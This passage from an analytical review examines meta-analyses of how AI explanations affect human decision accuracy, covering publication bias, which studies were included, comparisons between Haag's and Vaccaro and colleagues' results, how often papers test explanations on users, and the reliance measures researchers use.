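The pattern is less certain than the table suggests. The high-risk figure rests on nine results from four studies, which may have had something else in common, such as easier tasks. A high-risk rating can also reflect poor reporting, since articles often didn't describe how people were assigned to groups. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies found the larger benefit (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance.

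Another worry is publication bias. If researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, the published small experiments will tend to show large effects, because a small experiment needs a large effect to reach significance. Egger's test checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and a result of zero means no such tendency. Haag got 0.27 for the comparison with AI advice alone (−0.54 to 1.07) and 0.72 for the comparison with no help (−2.44 to 3.87), and concluded that publication bias was unlikely.

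That conclusion is too confident for the comparison with no help, because the interval is wide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, ran a similar test on a larger set of experiments comparing people with and without AI help. They got 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16), a clear sign that small studies reported larger gains. Haag's interval easily includes a bias of that size. Some of the apparent benefit of AI help may therefore come from failures going unpublished, though this doesn't affect the much smaller estimate of what explanations add.

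### Which experiments are in the average

Few user studies qualified for the meta-analysis. Haag's database search found 150 articles that tested feature attribution, examples or counterfactuals on people. Of these, 83 didn't report how well people did the task. Among the other 67, 19 had no suitable control group, 19 had an unsuitable design, 12 didn't measure decisions that were simply right or wrong, and 7 didn't show the explanation during the task. That left 10 articles, and Haag found the other 17 in the meta-analysis by following citations.

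Haag also excluded 15 articles in which people predicted what a model would output. This makes the average more relevant to real decisions, though at least one such task seems to have been included. The SimEvals experiment that asked whether increasing a feature would increase a model's output is listed as a question about furniture prices. The experiment had no AI-only arm, so it could affect only the comparison with people who had no help.

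In the "unsuitable" designs, the same person worked under several conditions. Haag left them out because what people learn in one condition can affect how they do in the next. The precaution is reasonable, but it probably removed a disproportionate number of studies with experts. Experts are scarce, so researchers often test each one with and without explanations, as they did with the fraud analysts and the dermatologists.

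Nearly all the remaining studies seem to have tested novices. Haag's summaries describe only one of the 33 as using a medical population, and the same article also reports a study of the general public. The summaries usually leave out who took part, so the exact share with novices is unclear. But almost anyone could attempt most of the tasks, such as spotting rotten strawberries, matching a street photograph to a city, or deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat (three studies).

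Haag didn't test whether expertise changes the effect of explanations, and one study of medical participants would not have been enough. The 0.09 is best understood as an average for the people and tasks that researchers find convenient to study. The effect for professionals could be larger or smaller.

### Why other meta-analyses report different numbers

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles. It found that explained AI improved performance, but that explanations had no significant effect compared with the AI's predictions alone. Haag reports that their estimate of what explanations add was similarly small, and thinks it missed significance because they had so few articles. The two analyses are not independent, because Haag reused some of Schemmer and colleagues' statistics for articles that appear in both.

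Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered human-AI combinations in general, with or without explanations. People with an AI did better than people without one, by an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

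"AI alone" can mean two different things here. In Haag's comparison, a person makes the decision after seeing the AI's advice without an explanation. For Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI decides and nobody is involved. The figures therefore answer different questions:

| Question | Comparison | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does an explained AI help people? | People with explained AI and people without help | 0.52 (Haag) |
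| Does AI of any kind help people? | People with AI and people without it | 0.64 (Vaccaro and colleagues) |
| Does the explanation add anything? | People with explained AI and people with AI advice only | 0.09 (Haag) |
| Is it worth combining a person with an AI? | People with AI and the better of the two alone | −0.23 (Vaccaro and colleagues) |

The third row is the relevant one for a developer who has already decided to give staff an AI's advice and is considering whether to add explanations. The first row would make almost any explanation look good, as Alufaisan and colleagues pointed out about their own results. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 doesn't give the value of the advice alone, because the two figures come mostly from different experiments. In Haag's list of control groups, 10 of the 27 articles had people working without help and 23 had an AI-only arm, but only six had both.

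The results in the second and fourth rows can go in opposite directions within a single experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a large improvement but still below the AI's 73%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone.

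The pooled results follow the same pattern. The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They haven't tested this, but it would explain why AI help improved decisions in so many experiments with novices without achieving complementary performance.

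They also tested whether results differed between conditions with and without explanations, and between types of participant. Neither difference was significant, and they suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from comparing different experiments, not from randomly assigning people to see an explanation. Experiments with explanations may also have harder tasks or worse models. Haag's comparison avoids most of this problem and still found little benefit, so it better supports the same advice.

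The result for participant type is even easier to misread. It concerns whether some groups benefit more than others from working with AI, but the question about expertise is whether some groups benefit more from an added explanation. Answering that would require many experiments with experts that included an AI-only arm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some of their factors interact, but say they had too few studies to detect it. Much of the variation between results remained unexplained, with an I² of 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone.

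### How often researchers test explanations on people

Estimates of the share of papers that test explanations on people vary widely. Suh and colleagues found such a test in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence.

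Much of the gap comes from Suh and colleagues' keyword filter, which left only 253 papers to read. This guaranteed a low figure, because even if every one of those papers had included a study with people, they would have made up only 1.4% of all the papers. If one in five of all the papers had tested explanations on people, there would have been about 3,650 such papers, and the filter would have excluded more than nine-tenths of them.

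The samples also differ. Nauta and colleagues looked at prominent conferences, where many papers propose a new explanation method and need evidence that it works. Suh and colleagues searched a database covering every field, plus preprints, for any mention of explainable or interpretable AI. Their search probably brought in many papers that only apply an existing method, such as SHAP, to a new dataset. Those papers have no new method to test, so a low share of user studies among them is less worrying.

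The share can also vary with the kind of conference or topic. It was 11% in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of three machine-learning conferences. Suh and colleagues mention a survey of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning (training by reward), 8 of which included user testing, and another of 23 workshop papers, none of which did. The last two samples are too small to reveal much about the field.

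Reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers that failed the filter would show how much it missed. If 5% of them had tested an explanation on people, the overall share would rise from 0.7% to about 5.6%. My guess is that the true share for the whole database is several per cent, well below the one in five found at leading conferences.

All these surveys count any test with people, including one that asks them to rate an explanation's clarity. Most of the user studies Haag found in databases reported no measure of performance, so the share of papers that show whether people decide better is even smaller.

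### Who takes part and what they measure

Of the 22 papers on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In about 45% of the papers, the task had no connection to the participants' expertise. By contrast, the review of 73 user studies classed most of its healthcare studies as application-grounded, though studies with that label may still lack an AI-only arm or enough participants.

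The 22 papers used a wide range of measures:

| Measure | Papers using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Participants' confidence | 8 |

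Of the 22 papers, more measured over-reliance (trusting an AI too much) than under-reliance (ignoring its good advice). Only about five compared accuracy with and without the AI's advice. Twenty also measured feelings or opinions, such as trust, mental effort or how useful the advice seemed.

Raees and Papangelis included a paper only if it had an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so the table covers some of the more careful research on explanations. Even in these papers, the measures vary so much that they would be hard to combine in a meta-analysis. Accuracy is the most common measure, which helps explain why Haag pooled only accuracy.

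Raees and Papangelis also sorted the methods researchers had tried by whether they improved reliance. They list explanations based on examples or features as having no effect, and they list making people think before they see the advice as helpful. This kind of tally counts a non-significant result as a failure, however few people took part. If the effect were 0.09, an experiment with two groups and the review's average of 309 participants would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. A list of "no effect" results would therefore be likely even if explanations gave the small average benefit that Haag found.
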